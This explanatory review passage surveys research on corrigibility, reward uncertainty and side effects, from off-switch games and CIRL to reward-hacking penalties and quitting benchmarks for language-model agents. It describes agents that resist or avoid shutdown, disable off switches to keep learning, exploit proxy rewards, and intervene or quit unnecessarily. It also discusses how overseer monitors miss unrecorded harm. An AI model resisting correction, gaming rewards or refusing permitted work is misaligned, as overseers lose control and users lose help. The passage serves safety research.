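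The robot then chooses its query by minimax regret, which means it picks the one with the smallest worst-case loss compared with the best query it could have asked. Suppose it already knows a safe route, crossing the carpet would save 10 minutes, moving a box would save 6, and it can ask about only one of them. If it asks about the carpet, it loses at most 6 minutes, which happens when the carpet is off limits but it could have moved the box. If it asks about the box, it could lose 10, because the box may be off limits when it could have crossed the carpet. It therefore asks about the carpet.

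Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets in random places. Their algorithm always found a minimax-regret query, and it scaled better than checking every possible query. Its advantage over a greedy shortcut was largest when all ten carpets mattered and the robot could ask about four. The trials tested how well the algorithm chose questions, using a simulated user who always answered correctly.

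The robot's caution comes from its rule about unmentioned features, so it does not need a probability distribution over rewards. A badly chosen question may make it miss a shortcut but cannot cause a side effect. Unlike the expected-reward agent in the earlier vase example, the robot would also leave a vase alone until someone gave it permission, even with little at stake.

Sometimes every route disturbs something. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), the same researchers had the robot find a safe route, or prove that none existed, using as few questions as possible on average.

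### Effects that nobody foresees

A robot can ask about a carpet only if it knows its route will dirty it. Zhang and colleagues gave their robot a complete model of its surroundings, but *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) deals with agents that are unaware of their side effects, such as a robot that dirties a rug while pushing a box across it. Such a robot would not know to ask about the rug beforehand. The paper's remedies are to learn from users' feedback or to rearrange the surroundings.

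Asking helps only if the person can foresee the effect, too. In the off-switch example, suppose the 40% chance of −10 comes from damage that the person cannot predict. The person will always approve the action, because it is worth 2 on average. Proposing it is then worth 2, the same as acting without asking.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied what happens when each side knows something the other does not. In one of their games, an agent has some code for deleting files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the agent knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

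| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the human's best response is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which earns 1 on average. The two players do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which raises the average to 7/4. Under this best strategy, the agent acts without asking half the time, even though the human is rational and both players want the same thing.

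If the agent could tell the human which type of code it had, the human could make the right choice in every case, and the agent would earn 2 by always waiting. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that the agent loses nothing by always deferring if the human knows everything the agent knows, or if the agent can tell the human everything it has observed.

Partial remedies can make the agent ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the human at first saw only the first digit of the version number. Showing the human the full number raised the best average payoff from 1 to 4/3 but also made the agent ask less often. Letting the agent send one more kind of message can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues left open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

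An agent that acts without asking serves the human well if the payoffs include everything the human cares about. But Garber and colleagues noted that a payoff function may not capture all of the human's preferences. It often leaves out side effects, and an agent that does not ask gives the human no chance to object to them.

### Repeated and costly questions

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) relaxed other assumptions of the off-switch game. They found that small changes to the game could make the agent incorrigible, meaning that it would not let people correct it or shut it down, and that further changes could often fix this.

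Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the human responds to the first proposal by telling the agent to switch off. The agent learns that the proposed action is bad, but another action might be good, so it stays on to propose one. Freedman and Gleave suggested giving the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. An instruction to switch off then implies that the agent has nothing better to offer.

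Longer plans are also harder for people to judge, and an agent that expects people to make mistakes has more reason to ignore their judgment. It could ask only about small, simple steps, but it would then have to ask many questions. A robot that checked before picking up each mug would be almost useless, and an agent that takes the burden of asking into account will sometimes act without permission.

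Freedman and Gleave thought these failures were fairly mild, because the agents usually paused or sought more information instead of carrying out the plan the human had rejected. A commenter on their post questioned whether small steps are safe to approve, because a person approving individual bits sent over the internet would have little idea what those bits would do.

### When the agent has the wrong reward formula

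The off-switch theorem assumes that the agent interprets the human's choice correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes games in which a programming error prevents this. The human's preference is θ = 0 or θ = 1, with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. In 90% of plays the agent has the correct formula. In the other 10% it has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54.

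The faulty agent is still uncertain about θ and treats the human's advice as evidence. But it thinks the risky action is worth more than 1 for either value of θ, so it takes that action whatever the human says. In half of the faulty plays, or 5% of all plays, θ is 1 and the agent loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5 per play. Since no play can earn more than 2, the game has a negative expected value whatever the human does. Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the agent treats the instruction as more evidence about θ.

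If the designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown instruction, the human can recommend the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys. This earns 1 when the agent works and 0 when it is faulty, averaging 0.9. But the expected value becomes negative again if the agent can avoid the state in which the human can shut it down.

Carey also tried changing the agent's incentives. A large reward for shutting down made even a working agent shut down, so the agent achieved nothing. A reward equal to what the agent would have earned by continuing worked only if avoiding the button had some downside for the agent. The faulty agent avoided the button if doing so brought even a small benefit.

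A sign error could ruin almost any agent, whether or not it is uncertain about its reward. But people need a shutdown button most when other safeguards have failed, and Carey argued that the button should work even if the agent has the wrong prior or reward formula. Carey recommended a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately and that the agent would have no incentive to remove. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL.

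### Fully updated deference

An agent that defers because people know more than it does will have less reason to defer as it learns, even without a programming error. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. In the off-switch example, an agent that is 60% sure of its action should wait for a human who is wrong 2% of the time. Once it has watched people long enough to be 99% sure, it does better by ignoring the same human.

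If the agent can foresee this, it may resist shutdown from the start so that it can finish learning and then act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that an agent with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needed to know, and only then decide whether to go ahead.

That might be harmless if the agent learned the true reward. But what it learns depends on its prior and its model of human behaviour, and if either is wrong, more data may not correct the error. The agent could then hold to a mistaken reward as firmly as if the designer had programmed it, and dismiss people's protests as human error. Making the uncertainty permanent would not help, because an agent that cannot learn more from people has no reason to defer to them.

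*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, taken from the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an agent that predicts what its preference learning will conclude and then ignores people who say the process has gone wrong. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute held workshops on designing an agent without this and related faults, but nobody came up with a really good idea.

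One reply is that the argument combines two separate problems. If the true reward is among the agent's candidates and its beliefs are accurate, it will refuse to shut down only when it has good reason to think that shutting down would be worse for people by their own standards. Such an agent has the right goals even though it is not corrigible. On this view, the real dangers are a prior that omits the true reward and competitive pressure on developers to favour effective action over accurate beliefs. Some defenders add that the agent need not learn the reward perfectly. For example, a household robot can do its job well enough without discovering the ideal cleaning schedule.

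This reply weakens the argument as an objection to reward uncertainty in general, but it also implies that uncertainty can make a wrong prior less dangerous only while the agent still has a lot to learn from people. This limit matters to the critics, many of whom want agents to be corrigible because they expect the prior to be wrong, and had hoped that uncertainty would reduce the danger. It is unclear how long agents will have that much to learn, and whether models of human behaviour can improve quickly enough to keep up with more capable agents.

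### Deference without uncertainty

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference a goal in its own right. The agent has five separate goals, in order of priority: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, limiting its impact, and doing its task. The goals are weighted so that success at the task can never compensate for failing to wait. Nayebi proves that in a one-round version of Garber and colleagues' game, this agent always waits, whatever each side knows and however certain the agent is about the human's preferences.

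Waiting does not guarantee a good outcome, and Nayebi also proved that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good. The proof that this design benefits people assumes that the human will switch the agent off whenever stopping seems better than continuing, given what they know. A human who cannot foresee a side effect may still approve the action that causes it. Any protection against that effect would have to come from the agent's goal of limiting impact, which is an impact penalty with inaction as its baseline.

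## Does reward uncertainty work for learned reward models and language-model agents?

Most of the agents discussed so far reasoned over a short list of features or candidate rewards. Developers of language models rarely have such a list. They collect human judgements of a model's outputs, train a neural network called a reward model to predict those judgements, and train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A reward model gives each output a single number, with no indication of how reliable that number is.

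The usual remedy is an ensemble. The developer trains several reward models, which may differ only in their random starting weights, and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. The agent then maximises

mean score − k × spread

where the spread is the standard deviation of the models' scores and k sets the degree of caution. This is a form of risk aversion, milder than worst-case planning, and it needs no skewed prior.

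### Disagreement and shared blind spots

Suppose four reward models score the robot's two routes past the vase. Two give the short route 13 and two give it 7, so its mean is 10 and its spread is 3. All four give the long route 8. A robot that picks the route with the higher mean takes the short one. If it instead subtracts k times the spread from each mean, it takes the long route when k is greater than two-thirds. With k = 1, for example, the short route scores 7.

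Suppose the human judgements all came from rooms without vases. The four models have learned only that quick deliveries are good, so they all give the short route 10 and the long route 8. The spread is zero, so the robot breaks the vase however large k is. An effect that nobody anticipated is likely to be missing from the training data too, so the penalty can be zero in the case that motivated the 2016 proposal.

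Inverse reward design handles this case better because it leaves the reward weight on anything absent from training at its prior. An ensemble has no explicit prior. Its members' scores for unfamiliar things depend on their architecture, training data and starting weights, and the members often share the same architecture and data.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found this problem in language models. Reward models that did equally well on familiar data gave very different scores once a language model was optimising against them. Ensembles reduced the language model's exploitation of reward-model errors, and those whose members had separate pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training. Neither kind eliminated the exploitation, because all members shared some errors.

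Like worst-case planning, the penalty needs a reference point. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between outputs, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Suppose we add 6 to both scores from each of the two models that rank the short route lower. This doesn't change how either model ranks the routes, but all four models now give the short route 13, with no spread, while the long route has a mean of 11 and a spread of 3. With k = 1, the robot now takes the short route and breaks the vase. To prevent this, the developer has to measure every score against some fixed alternative.

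### Two tests on reward hacking

Much of the recent work in this area concerns reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high proxy reward in a way its designer did not intend. Reward hacking overlaps with side effects but is not the same problem. For example, a robot that breaks a vase while making a delivery causes a side effect, but it still completes the delivery it is rewarded for.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides by uncertainty instead of subtracting it. The agent keeps five estimates of each action's long-run value and receives reward ratings from three simulated people. With the settings in the experiments, an action's score is

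mean value / (1 + spread of the estimates + spread of the ratings)

When an action's value is negative, division raises its score if the value is uncertain, so a worse action can win. For example, an action worth −6 whose spreads are both 1 scores −2 and beats an action that is certain to be worth −3. Singha proved that uncertainty lowers the score only for actions with positive values.

The main test used a 10 × 10 grid with a goal that gave a reward of 10 and three traps that gave a deceptive reward of 4. Over the last 100 episodes of training, a standard deep Q-learning agent visited traps 4,289.5 times on average, and Singha's agent visited them 274.0 times, a fall of 93.6%. Three more conservative learning algorithms did no better than the standard one. In a smaller grid, measuring both kinds of uncertainty without acting on them reduced trap visits only from 16.2 to 13.5. Discounting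 by the spread of the value estimates alone reduced visits to 4, discounting by the ratings alone to 9, and using both to about zero.

These results provide little evidence about unanticipated dangers, because Singha made one simulated person's ratings five times noisier at the traps than elsewhere, so the disagreement was greatest where the danger was. It is also unclear how well the agent did its task. Its true return in the smaller grid was −4.0, which equals the total penalty for 40 steps without reaching the goal, but its observed return of 9.1 suggests that it did reach the goal. Singha reported a gap of 3.2 between the two returns, although these figures differ by 13.1.

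A second approach replaces the ensemble with a set of possible rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy, which is a way of behaving that the designer already has. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r in the situations this policy visits. Elsewhere the two may differ without limit. The agent then plans for the worst true reward consistent with that assumption. After rescaling the proxy so that the reference policy's average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, this means maximising

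r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

where P is the new policy's average proxy reward and D is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy's. If r is 0.6, a plan with P = 1 and D = 2 scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. A more modest plan with P = 0.8 and D = 0.89 scores 0.48 − 0.4 = 0.08. The agent prefers the modest plan, which is guaranteed to beat the reference policy on the true reward as long as the assumption about r holds.

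Worst-case planning again becomes a penalty for departing from a baseline. The baseline here is a known policy, as Amodei and colleagues had suggested, but the method does not ensure that this policy is safe.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and tomato watering, and on a small language model. They mainly compared it with ORPO, an earlier method that also penalises distance from a reference policy but relies on a single proxy. They also ran a version of ORPO that estimates the distance more accurately. The table gives the true reward, which the agents did not receive in training. Higher is better, and the insulin figures are in thousands.

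| | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.0 | −79.7 | 6.0 | 15.97 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.8 | −49.7 | 9.1 | 16.51 |
| ORPO, better distance estimate | −799 | −11.1 | −48.3 | 8.0 | – |
| Worst case over all rewards | −750 | −11.0 | −48.2 | 8.2 | 16.32 |
| Worst case over listed features | −675 | −9.9 | – | – | – |
| Average of five reward models | – | – | – | – | 16.12 |

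The new method did much better than ORPO on worst-case reward, scoring −268 against about −19,600 in traffic, partly because it optimises worst-case reward directly. On the true reward, it beat ORPO in two settings and lost in three. ORPO had an advantage in this comparison because it was tuned using the true reward, which a real designer could not do.

Liu and colleagues averaged the scores of five reward models, and this ensemble improved only slightly on the reference policy. They didn't penalise the spread between the scores, so the agent made no use of the models' disagreement. The result is evidence against averaging, but it doesn't show how well a spread penalty would have worked.

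The method is also sensitive to r, which the designer has to guess. In traffic, only two of the nine values that Liu and colleagues tried produced a policy better than the reference.

Neither paper was designed to measure side effects, but the pandemic test comes close. The proxy counts infections and features of the lockdown policy, and the true reward also counts political cost, so the difference between them shows how much political cost each policy incurred. The reference policy and the worst-case method incurred none, while ORPO incurred 2.2. The version of the worst-case method that considered only the features listed in the proxy incurred 4.0, the most of any, although its better results on the other features gave it the highest true reward. Considering rewards outside the designer's list therefore seems to have helped avoid political cost. However, the version of ORPO with the better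 distance estimate also incurred none, so staying close to known behaviour may explain the result without worst-case planning.

### An assistance game with many goals

Assistance games are another way to use reward uncertainty, but for years researchers solved them only in small environments, because the machine has to plan over everything the human might want. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled them up in *AssistanceZero*, where an assistant helps a person build a structure in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10^400 possible structures the person wants.

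The assistant uses a neural network to predict the person's next actions and the rewards, then uses those predictions to search ahead through possible moves. This method extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a network with search. The assistant outperformed assistants trained by imitating people or by reinforcement learning without planning. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

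This result weakens the objection that assistance games are too hard to solve outside toy problems. But it provides little evidence about side effects, because the researchers measured help with building. Every possible goal was a structure to build, and the true goal was always among the candidates, so the researchers did not test what happens when people care about something the designer left out.

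### Penalising changes in what the agent can do

The shared blind spot arises because the members of an ensemble learn from the same data. Attainable utility preservation avoids this by using rewards that need not come from data at all. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random, and the agent works out how well it could do at each of them after a given action and after doing nothing. It then maximises

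task reward − λ × (total change in attainable rewards) / (total attainable after doing nothing)

Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, and the robot could earn 10 from each if it did nothing. One depends on the vase being whole, so breaking the vase reduces what the robot could earn from that reward to 0. The total change is 10 out of 20, so the short route is worth 10 − λ/2, and the robot takes the long route, worth 8, whenever λ is above 4. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from acquiring new abilities.

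Nobody has to think of the vase in advance, as long as at least one auxiliary reward is sensitive to it. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the idea in large simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where an agent's actions can disrupt patterns unrelated to its task. With a single random auxiliary reward, the agent completed its task and avoided many of the side effects. This experiment tested side effects directly, unlike those in the two reward-hacking papers.

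But random rewards carry no information about what people value, so the penalty can discourage welcome changes. It also doesn't penalize harm that leaves the agent's own abilities intact. For example, an agent that sends a private document to the wrong person may still be able to do everything it could do before.

The calculation is also impractical for a language model working with files and websites, because it requires the best achievable result for every auxiliary reward. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace those results with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. The penalty on an action is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for that action and its score for a safe baseline action. Unlike the spread of an ensemble, this penalty can be large even when the overseers agree completely.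 If five overseers all score an action 3 points away from the baseline, the penalty is 15.

The method also adjusts the weight on the penalty as the agent works:

new λ = old λ + η × (observed loss − target)

Here η is the step size. With a step size of 0.1 and a target of 10%, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss ends up no higher than the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

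They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which unethical choices can pay. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as overseers, each looking out for a different kind of wrong. One game gave these averages over ten runs:

| | Ethical violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
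| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest target reduced violations by about 40% without lowering reward, while the tightest reduced them by about 70% but lowered reward by about 25%. In a separate code-editing test, the method also kept unwanted changes close to the target rate, but the agent solved fewer tasks.

The guarantee depends on someone or something observing the loss. In MACHIAVELLI, a language model counted violations from a fixed list of categories, and the same counts determined the safe baseline. If an action causes harm that nobody records, the rule counts it as harmless and lowers λ, so the agent becomes less cautious. The proof also assumes that every action other than the baseline receives some penalty. If all the overseers miss a side effect and score the action the same as the baseline, no value of λ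 will prevent the action. Overman and Bayati added that a method for controlling an average rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

### Stopping and asking

A simpler option is to tell a language-model agent to stop when it is unsure. This amounts to reward uncertainty only if the agent is unsure about what the user wants. Researchers often measure a model's confidence by the probabilities it assigns to words, by the consistency of its repeated answers, or by asking it directly. These measures mostly concern whether an answer is correct. An agent can be 99% confident that a command will delete a folder without knowing whether the user wants to keep it. It can also be unsure which of two copies of a file is newer when the user would be happy with either.

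Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, studied behaviour instead of confidence. They gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and medical records. The instructions were well-meant but left out something important. In one example, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two.

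Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting, and the second allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences from any available action or lacked the information to act safely. Stopping to ask the user for clarification counted as quitting. Another language model graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

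Permission to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. The strict instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03, but the models varied widely:

| | Safety, before → after | Helpfulness, before → after | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

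The six proprietary models lost about 0.10 in helpfulness on average, while the six open models gained about 0.04. The loss was small partly because of the tasks chosen. Most of the models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with, so they had little to lose by stopping, and going ahead was often a mistake on these tasks. The results therefore give little idea of how much useful work an agent would abandon on ordinary tasks.

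*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) included tasks where going ahead was right. Under its strict rule, the agent should act without asking if some action is acceptable under every possible reading of the request, and ask only if there is no such action. For example, if a group hasn't said which of two apartment features matters more, but the same apartment is best either way, the agent should choose it without asking. If the request is impossible, the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints.

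The benchmark has 4,320 tasks in matched pairs, one where the agent should act and one where it should intervene by asking or proposing a change. GPT-6-Astra and Claude-5-Sonnet often intervened unnecessarily but rarely failed to intervene when they should have. GPT-6-Astra chose correctly in 92.6% of tasks, and 303 of its 321 errors were on tasks where it should have acted. It erred on 14% of those tasks and on under 1% of the tasks where it should have intervened. For Claude-5-Sonnet, these error rates were about 22% and 4%.

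Some of this excess caution came from how the researchers asked for answers. On a separate set of 540 pairs, GPT-6-Astra got both decisions right in 76.7% of pairs under the original instructions, and in 98.3% when the prompt specified what each answer had to contain. The tasks were the same, so uncertainty about what people wanted cannot explain all the errors.

Li and colleagues measured correct decisions rather than safety, and their tasks state every possible reading of the request. A deployed agent has to come up with the readings itself. If it never considers that someone might care about the vase, the short route will look acceptable under every reading it has, and it will follow the rule and go ahead.
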